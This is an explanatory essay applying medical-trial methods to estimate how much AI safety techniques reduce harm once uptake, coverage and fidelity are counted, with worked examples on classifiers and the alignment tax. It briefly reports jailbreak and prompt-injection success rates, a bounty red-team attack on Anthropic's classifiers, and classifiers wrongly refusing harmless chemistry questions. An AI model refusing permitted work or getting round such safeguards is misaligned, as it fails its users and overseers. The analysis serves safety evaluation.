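# Judging AI Safety Techniques by Real Uptake

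## How a technique that works can fail to reduce risk

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether through its own mistakes or through misuse. Researchers usually judge a technique in a study, where they apply it to a model, attack or test that model, and count how many fewer harmful results it produces than an unprotected one. This measures what the technique can do when someone applies it carefully. Outside the study, developers can ignore the technique and users can often switch it off, so a technique that works in a study may still fail to reduce risk.

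A technique that works may reduce risk very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because adoption and implementation vary between developers and between settings. (A safeguard is a technical measure that stops or limits harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system.) Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (October 2026) reports a warning from two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that AI companies have often run models internally without deploying the safeguards. This is testimony from two people and does not include a count of systems. But if they are right, the quality of the safeguards made no difference to those models.

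### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, and their terms apply well to AI safety. Efficacy is how much a technique reduces a harm when a developer applies it fully and as designed. Effectiveness is how much it reduces the harm in ordinary use, including any gaps in how it is applied. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, summarize efficacy as "can it work?" and effectiveness as "does it work in practice?"

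A technique must work under ideal conditions (efficacy) to work in ordinary use (effectiveness), but efficacy does not guarantee effectiveness. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, which draws on Brian Flay's 1986 paper on the subject, points out that without an earlier efficacy trial, no one can tell why a treatment in general use failed to improve health. The treatment may have been useless, or patients may never have properly received it. The same would be true of a safety technique that companies rolled out with no visible fall in harm.

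Nilsen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two numbers to the conditions of the study. Efficacy trials tend to have selected, motivated participants and close supervision, while ordinary clinics have busy staff with uneven training. An AI company's safety team testing its own method on its own model is in much the same position as the well-funded teaching hospital. Even studies of real-world effectiveness often bring extra money and monitoring, so a successful pilot can also make a technique look better than it would be in ordinary use.

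*Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* also distinguishes efficacy from effectiveness by who gets counted. Efficacy concerns the people who receive a treatment, while effectiveness concerns everyone offered it, including those who never turn up. Trial statisticians use the second idea in intention-to-treat analysis.

### The links between a good study and less harm

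Public health researchers have measured where the benefit of a service is lost. *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage* (Strong, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step "cascade" that starts with everyone who needs a service and ends with those who got the expected benefit. Counting people at every step shows which step needs fixing. If many mothers reach a clinic but few reach one with the right supplies, more publicity will not help. Simple coverage figures count everyone who reached the service, so they can overstate the benefit.

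The losses can be large. Across 39 low- and middle-income countries, *Socioeconomic inequalities in effective service coverage* puts the average loss for reproductive, maternal and child health at 26.7 percentage points before people reached a service at all, a further 20.1 points before they received the care itself, and another 16.2 points once quality entered the count. Added together that is 63 points, which would leave little more than a third of those in need with care of adequate quality. (The sum is rough, since the averages may not cover exactly the same services at each step.)

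For AI the chain has five links. Take a classifier, which is a model that reads inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Say that in a study it blocks 90 of every 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. Here is how each link could break, in invented examples:

- A developer has to adopt it. Uptake is the extent to which developers adopt a technique in systems that people use, whether sold or internal. A start-up reads the study, agrees with it, and launches without the classifier because the launch is in two weeks and no customer has asked.
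- The developer has to put it where the danger is. Coverage is the share of the risky use of an adopter's systems to which the developer applies the technique. A company installs the classifier on its public chatbot and leaves it off the interface it sells to programmers, which is where the dangerous requests arrive.
- The developer has to apply it as designed. Fidelity is how closely the technique in use matches the version that researchers tested. Chemistry students complain about blocked homework, so an engineer loosens the threshold until the complaints stop, and the classifier now misses half of what it used to catch.
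- The developer has to keep it. The engineer who maintained the classifier changes jobs, the company releases a new model, and nobody reconnects the old filter.
- Users have to leave it on. This one rarely applies to a classifier, so take a coding assistant that asks before it deletes files. After the fortieth question in a morning, the user clicks "always allow".

Modest losses at several stages can combine into a large one. Suppose a classifier has 90% efficacy in a study, its adopters' systems account for half of all risky use, it covers 60% of the risky use on those systems, and the deployed version works 70% as well as the one studied. It then stops about 19 of every 100 dangerous requests (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19). Even this may be an overestimate, because it assumes that people blocked on one chatbot don't try another.

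Health researchers rarely measure the whole chain either. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 400 studies of how organisations, most of them in health care, put new methods into practice. About four in ten studies looked at fidelity and a quarter at adoption. Only about one in six looked at penetration, which is the number of people who get a treatment divided by the number who could, and is close to what coverage means here. Few tested whether these outcomes changed people's health.

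Strong and colleagues note that the cascade works best when one treatment leads to one outcome, as with cataract surgery. Care in pregnancy involves more than 20 recommendations, and it is hard to tell which of them produced a healthy baby. AI developers increasingly stack several safeguards on one system, which makes it similarly hard to credit a fall in harm to any one of them.

### The techniques in question

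Seven techniques come up again and again in this debate:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the version called adversarial training, developers invent attacks on the model and train it to resist them.
- Classifiers sit outside the main model and screen what goes in, what comes out or what the system does. They need extra computing power to run.
- Monitoring of a model's reasoning means that a person or another model reads the "chain of thought", the working that many models write out before they answer, and looks for signs of deception or harmful plans.
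- Watermarks are faint patterns in AI-generated text, images or sound that let a detector recognise them later. Some kinds of editing remove them.
- Permission prompts make an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer or the web by itself, stop and ask a person before it takes certain steps. They depend on the person paying attention, and people tend to trust such systems more than they should.
- Filtering of training data removes dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, before the model learns from it.
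- Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Different safety techniques can fail to reduce risk at different points. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, separates model-level measures from deployment-level ones. Data filtering and refusal training change the model itself, so they carry over to every product that uses it. Classifiers, reasoning monitors and permission prompts belong to a particular deployment, so a company can include them in one product and leave them out of the next.

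This division is less clear for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data beforehand appears to hold up better against retraining.

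### The alignment tax

People in the field usually explain why a developer would skip a good technique by pointing to an alignment tax, or safety tax. This is the performance, money, time or users that a developer loses by building a safer AI system instead of a less safe one. ("Alignment" is the work of getting an AI system to do what people want.) Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described it as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

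LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system. Real cases presumably fall in between.

Christiano distinguished two responses, paying the tax and reducing it. The EA Forum's summary of his view lists persuading individual companies to pay it and helping groups of companies coordinate to pay it together. Reducing it means either advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. Roughly, paying the tax is a job for policy and reducing it is a job for engineering. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah read it that way in a comment on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), writing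 that part of the job of policy work is to improve our ability to pay technical taxes.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His figures date from the GPT-3 era and are now of historical interest, but the categories have lasted.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned, such as a lower score on a task. Leike preferred to express the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model must always answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it must answer four times on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, but by the same reasoning it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

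A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to people who rate answers. Leike estimated this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost, which he called a rough guess. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model is deployed. The alignment process took nine months for GPT-3 and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its tools and data.

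Leike argued that these taxes "hinder adoption". If two companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily, even a 10% performance tax might leave the safer company unable to compete. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than they were. He admitted that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

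The alignment tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, because the small model had been trained to be helpful. Companies need little persuading to adopt that sort of alignment.

Technical papers now often use the term "safety tax" more narrowly. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason at length, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This definition is clear and easy to measure, but it leaves out money, delay and annoyed customers. A technique could therefore have no safety tax in this sense and still be too expensive for anyone to use.

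### The cost hypothesis and its rivals

All this suggests the hypothesis that safety techniques fail in practice mainly because they are too expensive, add too much latency (the wait before the user gets an answer), or reduce capability too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper from the group Geodesic Research about adding stories of well-behaved AI to a model's training data, makes a similar claim. The researchers write that developers are more likely to implement techniques with a low safety tax, which they measure by complexity and loss of general capability. This sounds like common sense, but they cite no evidence for it.

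It may well be true, but there are at least four other reasons a developer might not use a technique, and they call for different remedies.

Demand for a safeguard may be weak because the person who benefits from it is often not the person who pays for the product. A watermark on a chatbot's essay helps the teacher, but the customer is the student. If weak demand is the main obstacle, making watermarks free would change very little.

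Developers may doubt that the technique works, sometimes with good reason. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, attackers using prompt injection (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) could still get through about half the time when given ten attempts. A company that expects its filter to fail has less reason to install it at any price, so better evidence would help where a discount would not.

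Or the methods may be immature, with no finished product to adopt. One example is mathematical proof that a model meets a safety condition, which researchers could not yet scale to large models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues also call the technical protections on open-weight models "immature". More research is the remedy in both cases.

The last rival explanation is a lack of outside pressure. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, but these were largely voluntary, and no standardised external audits checked whether companies followed them. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), industry insiders told Mills that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. This explanation is hard to separate from cost, because Leike argued that companies in a competitive market cannot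 bear large alignment taxes if nobody enforces a common standard. A company would lose far fewer customers over the tax if every competitor had to bear it too.

The hypothesis also needs a narrow definition of "cost". If cost includes lost customers, doubts, management attention and anything else a developer might dislike, then every unused technique was too costly by definition, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Cost has to be something a researcher can measure separately from the decision to adopt, so money, latency and lost capability are sensible candidates. The hypothesis then makes testable predictions: low-cost techniques should be common, high-cost ones should be rare, and lowering a technique's cost should bring new adopters.

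The record looks mixed at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adversarial training as used on almost all leading models and content filters as widely used, though adversarial training requires repeatedly inventing new attacks and the filters need extra computing power. Both also protect a company from public embarrassment, which may be worth paying for.

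## Choosing which effect to estimate

Cost can only explain why developers skip useful techniques if someone has first shown which techniques are useful. The question "how much does this technique reduce harm?" has several correct answers, because the effect of applying a technique can be more than twice the effect of offering it. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to measure. Statisticians choose it before they choose a method, because different methods can give very different numbers for the same trial.

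### Four effects from one trial

Suppose investigators offer a treatment to a randomly chosen half of the people in a trial. Some of those who get the offer ignore it, and some of the others may obtain the treatment elsewhere. Write Z = 1 for a person who got the offer, X = 1 for a person who took the treatment, and Y = 1 for a person who suffered the harm. Pr[Y = 1 | Z = 1] is then the risk of harm among people who got the offer. Researchers commonly report four effects:

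- The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcome between those offered the treatment and those not offered it, whether or not they took it. The formula is Pr[Y = 1 | Z = 1] − Pr[Y = 1 | Z = 0].
- The per-protocol effect is the effect the treatment would have if everyone followed the instructions. It equals the risk if everybody took the treatment minus the risk if nobody did.
- The as-treated effect is the difference between people who took the treatment and people who did not, ignoring who got the offer. The formula is Pr[Y = 1 | X = 1] − Pr[Y = 1 | X = 0].
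- The complier effect is the effect on people who take the treatment if offered it and otherwise do not.

A health ministry deciding whether to send out invitations needs the intention-to-treat effect, since it can invite people but cannot make them come. A patient deciding whether to accept wants to know what the treatment does when someone takes it. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* (Swanson, Holme et al., 2015) adds that the intention-to-treat effect can go out of date. If a trial convinces the public that a treatment works, more people will accept it, and the effect of offering it will grow.

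According to *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, offering a treatment has the same effect as the treatment itself if everyone complies, or if people's outcomes would be the same whether or not they complied. Otherwise, an intention-to-treat analysis gives a biased estimate of what full compliance would achieve.

A "per-protocol analysis" often just means that the researchers dropped everyone who failed to follow instructions and compared the rest. This usually doesn't give the per-protocol effect, because following instructions wasn't randomly assigned. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* gives the example of heart patients who take a new drug faithfully and also take their blood pressure pills, which may be why they have less heart disease. As-treated comparisons have the same weakness.

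### Deriving the complier effect

Estimating the complier effect avoids this problem because it uses only the random offer. The derivation starts by sorting people into four types. Always-takers take the treatment with or without the offer, and never-takers refuse it either way. Compliers take it only if offered. Defiers take it only if not offered.

The offer does not change what always-takers and never-takers do. If the offer affects health only through the treatment, it does not change their outcomes either. Suppose also that there are no defiers. Any difference between the two arms of the trial must then come from the compliers:

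intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

Nobody can pick out every complier by name, but their share is easy to find. In the arm with the offer, compliers and always-takers take the treatment. In the other arm only always-takers do. Subtracting the second uptake figure from the first leaves the compliers, so:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (uptake with the offer − uptake without it)

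Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved a general version of this result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, which is why economists call the complier effect a local average treatment effect. The result depends on five assumptions.

The first is that chance decides who gets the offer. The second is that the offer changes uptake, which researchers can check in the data. The size of that change matters because they divide by it, and dividing by a very small number turns a small error into a large one.

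The third assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that the offer affects the outcome only through the treatment. Swanson and colleagues describe how this could fail in cancer screening, where the invitation letter alone might worry people into healthier habits. The estimated effect of screening would then include the effect of the letter.

The fourth is that there are no defiers. Imbens and Angrist thought this plausible for the Vietnam-era draft lottery. Lower lottery numbers made conscription more likely, so a man who would serve with a high number would surely also serve with a lower one. They thought it unlikely where two officials screen applicants for a social programme. The more generous official may weigh the criteria differently and so reject some people whom the stricter one would accept.

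The fifth is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* notes that nearly all studies of cause and effect assume this. The assumption is reasonable for colonoscopies but much less so for AI companies.

### The colonoscopy trial

The NordICC trial shows how much these effects can differ. Its investigators drew 84,585 men and women aged 55 to 64 from population registries in Poland, Norway and Sweden, and invited 28,220 of them, chosen at random, to have one screening colonoscopy. Only 11,843 (42.0%) came. After ten years, the risk of colorectal cancer was 0.98% in the invited group and 1.20% in the uninvited group (Bretthauer, 2022). The intention-to-treat effect was therefore a fall of 0.22 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. At that rate, it takes 455 invitations to prevent one cancer.

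The uninvited group had no screening in the trial, so the difference in uptake was 42 percentage points. The complier effect is 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52 percentage points. The trial's published per-protocol estimate is smaller, at 0.38 points. The estimated risk falls from 1.22% without screening to 0.84% if everyone invited had been screened, a relative reduction of 31%.

Chance could account for the difference. Dividing the margins of error on the intention-to-treat effect by 0.42 gives a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.88 points for the complier effect, which includes 0.38. The two figures also concern different people and rest on different assumptions. The simple ratio describes the 42% who came, and it relies on the random invitation. The per-protocol figure is meant to describe everyone, and it comes from a statistical model that corrected for age, sex and country but not for any other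 differences between the people who came and those who stayed away.

They were different. According to *When gold standards are not so golden*, 102 of the screened people had colorectal cancer within the ten years. The invited group had 259 cases in all, so the other 157 were among the 16,377 people who stayed away. The uninvited group was about twice as large and had 622 cases, which is equivalent to 311 in a group the size of the invited one. If 157 of those 311 were among the sort of people who would have stayed away, then 154 were among the sort who would have come. That makes a risk of 1.3% for people willing to come and just under 1.0% for people who were not. (These are raw counts that ignore deaths and emigration, so they give a complier effect of 0.44 points instead of 0.52.)

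People at higher risk were more likely to come for screening. This was partly because Norwegians had a higher risk than Poles and came more often, 61% against 33%. The model corrected for that difference. But Bretthauer and the other investigators also saw signs that high-risk people within Poland were especially likely to come, which age and sex would not capture. If so, the model compared screened people with a group at somewhat lower risk, which hides part of the benefit. The investigators thought their per-protocol estimates were probably too low.

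The two approaches give nearly the same relative risk. A fall from 154 cases to 102 is a relative risk of 0.66. The investigators' main figure was 0.69, and they also got 0.66 when they checked it with a different method. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* (Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister, 2025) lists a later re-analysis by Shi and colleagues that used the random invitation and gave relative risks of 0.59 and 0.65 under different assumptions.

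For deaths from colorectal cancer, the order reverses. The risk was 0.28% in the invited group and 0.31% in the uninvited group, so the simple ratio gives a fall of about 0.07 percentage points. The per-protocol estimate is a fall from 0.30% to 0.15%, about twice as large. There were few deaths and the margins of error are wide, so the difference between the two estimates may be chance. People who accept invitations to screening may also be more likely to survive a cancer anyway.

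Brenner and colleagues also dispute some of the trial's inputs. Surveys suggest that 20% to 40% of people this age in the trial's countries would have had a colonoscopy in the previous ten years even without an invitation, but Bretthauer reports no meaningful amount of such screening in the uninvited group. If a fifth of everyone the trial did not screen had a colonoscopy elsewhere, uptake would be about 54% in the invited group and 20% in the uninvited group, and the complier effect would rise to about 0.65 points.

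They also argue that cancer registries record cases late, and that the missing cases would mostly be in the uninvited group. They estimate that a two-year delay could have hidden half of the benefit, a kind of error that randomisation does not prevent.

None of these figures shows what a colonoscopy would do for people who refuse one. Swanson and colleagues examined this question in an earlier Norwegian trial of sigmoidoscopy, which inspects only the lower part of the bowel. Of the people aged 55 to 64 who were invited, 65% came. The rest were much less healthy, and 16.2% of them died within ten years, compared with an estimated 7.0% of compliers if they had not been screened.

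The complier effect in that trial was a 0.3-point fall in cancer risk. For the whole population, the same assumptions only place the effect between a fall of 0.7 points and a rise of 34.5 points. The upper limit is the absurd case in which screening would give cancer to everyone who stayed away. If we assume screening would not raise these people's risk, the range narrows to a fall of between 0.2 and 0.7 points. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from medical knowledge, not the trial.

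### Why people who take their placebo live longer

It is tempting to skip all this and compare the people who took a treatment with the people who did not. The Coronary Drug Project is the standard warning. It tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack, including clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, by Curt Furberg, gives the death rates over five years from the project's 1980 analysis:

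| Group | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took fewer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

Men who took the inert placebo properly did just as well as men who took clofibrate properly, so the top row is not good evidence that clofibrate saves the lives of those who take it properly. The overall difference between the clofibrate and placebo groups was small enough to be chance. Men who take their pills reliably seem to differ from men who do not, perhaps because they look after themselves better or because sicker patients give up on pills.

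The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start, but this barely changed the result. An aspirin trial had a similar pattern. Among people on placebo, 5.1% of good adherers died, compared with 22.0% of poor adherers. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* even mentions a study in which people who took their placebo had better outcomes for car and workplace accidents.

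For years many researchers took this to mean that they should trust only intention-to-treat results. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, showed that this went too far. They had 39 measurements from the start of the trial for 2,787 men in the placebo group, and most of these were repeated every four months. In an earlier re-analysis, they had used the repeated measurements to cut the gap in deaths between good and poor adherers from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. With a better method, their main estimate was almost exactly zero, and other versions ranged from −0.7 to 4.5. The margins of error were about 12 points either way, so the result doesn't prove that the gap was zero, but it suggests that researchers can make a fair comparison if they have very rich data.

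### Careful and careless developers

Comparing AI developers that use a safety technique with developers that do not can mislead in the same way. Suppose companies with a certain classifier have 2 cases of serious misuse per million conversations and companies without it have 10, so the classifier appears to prevent 8 per million. The companies that installed it may also check who their customers are and ban repeat offenders. If they had only 3 cases per million before they installed the classifier, it prevented 1 per million.

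The bias can also go the other way. A company may install a classifier because its model is unusually capable or its users unusually dangerous, much as high-risk people were more likely to turn up for a colonoscopy. A good classifier could then look useless because the companies using it would still have more misuse than companies without it.

Classifiers also find misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed. In NordICC, the colonoscopy itself detected 62 of the 102 cancers among screened people. Likewise, a developer will record more misuse once it starts looking for it, and one with no monitoring can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.

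Murray and Hernán's solution will rarely be available here. Nobody has 39 comparable measurements for each AI developer, repeated every four months. Even if someone did, there are too few leading developers for a statistical model to separate the influences of all 39. Comparing the same developer before and after it adopts a technique is more promising, although the developer may well change its model and other safeguards at the same time.

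### RE-AIM

Public health researchers have a checklist for studying the difference between a good trial result and a real benefit. It is called RE-AIM, after its five dimensions: reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019), in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, reviewed its first 20 years. *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* explains that reach and effectiveness concern individuals, adoption and implementation concern organisations, and maintenance concerns both. The dimensions carry over to AI fairly easily:

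| Dimension | Question in public health | Question for an AI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What share of the intended people take part, and are they typical? | What share of the risky use on adopters' systems does it screen? (coverage) |
| Effectiveness | How do outcomes change, for better and worse? | How many harmful attempts does it stop, and how many harmless requests does it block? |
| Adoption | Which organisations take part, and how do they differ from the rest? | Which developers use it? (uptake) |
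| Implementation | Do staff deliver the programme consistently, and what does it cost? | Does it match the version that researchers tested, and what does it cost to run? (fidelity and cost) |
| Maintenance | Does the programme last, and do its benefits? | Is it still running after the next model release? |

"Effectiveness" in RE-AIM is narrower than the effectiveness that contrasts with efficacy, which depends on all five dimensions.

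RE-AIM evaluators ask how many participants there are and whether they are typical. *Test@work*, a study of HIV testing on building sites, gives the usual reason for the second question, which is that a carefully chosen population can inflate the effect. RE-AIM does not estimate cause and effect, though, so a technique could do well on all five dimensions even if the evaluation compared careful developers with careless ones.

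### The unit, the offer, the protocol and the outcome

Anyone who wants to use the four effects for AI has to define four things that a medical trial usually makes obvious.

The unit of analysis could be a developer, a product, a user account or a single request. Studies of efficacy mostly count requests, but developers decide whether to adopt a technique, so a study of uptake has to count developers. Some techniques need two levels of analysis. For example, a company switches on permission prompts, and its users then decide whether to read them. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* covers the same problem in medical trials, where investigators assign whole groups but individual members may not comply.

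The offer is harder to define, because publishing a paper, releasing free code and paying for installation could all count as one. An offer is useful for research only if it has a date and a known list of recipients, because researchers otherwise can't compare those who got it with those who did not.

The protocol is the full set of instructions for the technique. For a classifier, it specifies the version, the threshold for blocking, which products it screens, and what happens after it flags a request. A company that says only that it "uses classifiers" could be screening all of its traffic or a small part of it.

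The outcome people care about is real harm, such as a poisoning or a theft. Such harm is rare and hard to trace to a particular model, so researchers would probably count successful attempts to get harmful help from a model. This is a reasonable stand-in, but a successful attempt may not lead to harm, because most people who obtain dangerous instructions presumably never use them.

In an invented trial, a foundation picks 20 of 40 start-ups at random and offers them a free classifier. Twelve of the 20 install it, and two of the other 20 buy it anyway. A year later, harmful attempts succeed 30% of the time at start-ups that got the offer and 50% of the time at the others. The intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 20 percentage points. Uptake is 60% with the offer and 10% without it, a difference of 0.5, so the complier effect is a fall of 20 ÷ 0.5, or 40 points.

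The foundation should use the 20-point figure to decide whether the scheme was worth the money. The 40-point figure applies to start-ups that install the classifier only when it is free. If the offer changed nothing except the price, cost had been stopping these companies from installing it. The trial doesn't show what effect the classifier would have at the eight companies that turned down the free offer.

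### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Real AI development looks little like that trial, mainly because nobody assigns safety techniques to developers at random. Researchers can still calculate the ratio used to estimate a complier effect, but without a random offer, its numerator mixes the effect of the offer with differences between the companies. An AI company could randomise within its own product, for example by switching on a classifier for a random half of its accounts. This would show how well the classifier works at that company, but not whether other companies would adopt it.

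There are also very few leading AI developers. Even with more than 84,000 participants, NordICC's confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.37 percentage points. The result of a trial with a dozen AI companies might depend mostly on which group the largest company was assigned to.

Classifiers also face attackers who look for ways around them, whereas bowel cancer does not adapt to colonoscopes. A classifier's efficacy can therefore fall after a good study has measured it, even if the developer changes nothing.

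Finally, AI companies affect one another, which breaks the fifth assumption behind the complier effect. If one company installs a classifier and its rivals copy it, the rivals improve too, so comparing the companies makes the classifier look less useful than it is. If attackers move from the protected company to its rivals, the classifier looks more useful than it is, because the same attempts are counted twice, as a fall at the first company and a rise at the others. Ordinary customers who are tired of blocked requests may also move to systems with less protection.

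So nobody can directly observe the intention-to-treat effect of a safety technique across the AI industry. The practical alternative is to estimate each part of the effect separately and multiply the estimates, as in the earlier example of a classifier that stopped about 19 of every 100 dangerous requests.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier stops 95% of the harmful attempts it screens. The developers that adopt it apply it to 70% of the risky use of their systems, and these developers account for 60% of all risky use. It then stops:

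0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.399, or about 40% of all harmful attempts

The 95% is the classifier's efficacy, and the 40% is its effectiveness. Out of every 100 harmful attempts, 40 go to developers that never adopted the classifier. Another 18 go to adopters' products that do not have it. The classifier screens the other 42, stops 40 of them and misses 2.

The classifier screened 42% of attempts, coincidentally the same as the share of people who accepted the invitation in NordICC. The two shares also play the same role in the formula for the complier effect. Dividing the overall effect by the share screened (0.399 ÷ 0.42) gives 0.95 again.

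The calculation needs several assumptions, and most of them make the result look better than it would be:

- Harmful attempts follow the same pattern as risky use in general. If attackers prefer the unprotected products, so that only half of the attempts at adopters meet the classifier, it stops about 29% of all attempts instead of 40%.
- The version in use works as well as the version in the study. If it works only 70% as well, the total falls to 28%.
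- Every attempt would have succeeded without the classifier. If the model would already have refused half of the attempts that the classifier stops, then the classifier only makes a difference to 20 in every 100.
- People whom the classifier blocks give up instead of trying another model.
- All attempts are equally dangerous. If the few that get through come from the most skilled attackers, stopping 40% of attempts could prevent much less than 40% of the harm.

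Even a rough calculation like this can show where more work would help. Improving the classifier from 95% to 99% would stop fewer than 2 more attempts in every 100. Extending its coverage at existing adopters from 70% to 90% of risky use would stop about 11 more. Persuading developers who account for another 20% of all risky use to adopt it, with the same coverage, would stop about 13 more.

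## Measuring what a technique costs

A technique's costs to a developer are measured in several different units. A classifier uses computing power, makes users wait and blocks some harmless requests. Safety training can lower a model's test scores. Every technique takes engineers' time and may delay a release. There is no agreed way to combine these into one number, so a good study reports each separately.

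Each cost is a difference between two situations, one with the technique and one without it:

| Cost | What to compare | What an average can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The same model's scores on the same tests, before and after | A large loss in one subject |
| Computing | The cost of serving the same requests with and without the technique | Some kinds of request that cost far more to check |
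| Latency | The time to the first word and to the full answer, for the same requests | Long waits for the few requests that get an extra check |
| Wrongly refused requests | Refusals of the same harmless requests with and without the technique | One profession that gets most of the refusals |
| Engineering time | Hours the team spent, minus hours it would have spent anyway | A large first-time cost spread over many later models |
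| Delay | The real release date and the likely date without the technique | A long delay to one product |

Measuring a technique's effect requires keeping everything else the same, which Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with its rivals did not do. Testing one model before and after safety training is much better, but the details of the test still matter. For example, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limited each model to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking and answering. A model that thinks for longer after safety training could score lower just because it runs out of tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must involve a trade-off.

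For latency, the slowest requests matter more than the average. Suppose a check adds two seconds to 5% of requests and nothing to the rest. The average wait rises by only a tenth of a second, but one request in 20 becomes annoyingly slow.

Papers rarely give a separate figure for engineering time. The number of authors is a rough guide, and the two Anthropic papers discussed below have about 40 and about 30. A company copying the finished method would presumably need far fewer people, so it helps to measure the work of developing a technique separately from the work of copying it. Safety work adds delay only if it holds up the release, so a team that finishes before the rest of the product is ready adds none, however many hours it worked.

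### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed costs for its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that protect a chatbot against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One classifier checks the user's prompt and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model generate examples from it.

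The main test used classifiers that screened only for help with chemical weapons. On a set of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% on its own and 95% with the classifiers.

The researchers estimated the computing cost by counting the tokens that the main model and the classifiers would read and write in 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot. At Anthropic's public rates, the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost. The average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so nearly all of the classifiers' work was reading prompts. The percentage would be lower for a service with short prompts and long answers, because the main model's output tokens cost more than its input tokens and the classifiers write almost nothing.

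The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the margin of error is nearly 0.2 points either way.

Most of those 5,000 conversations presumably had nothing to do with chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had been willing to answer, about nine times the general rate. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. A research chemist might give up on the product because of these classifiers, though a schoolchild doing homework would hardly notice them. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

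The 0.38-point figure applies only to the chemical weapons version. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. So the strongest evidence that the classifiers work comes from a different classifier than the one shown to add few refusals.

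Keeping latency low also sacrificed some of the classifier's efficacy. The researchers chose the less accurate of two designs for the output classifier because it let them more easily show users the answer as the model wrote it. In about 1.2% of attacks, the system cut off the answer only after it had revealed harmful information. A list of added costs would not include this loss of efficacy.

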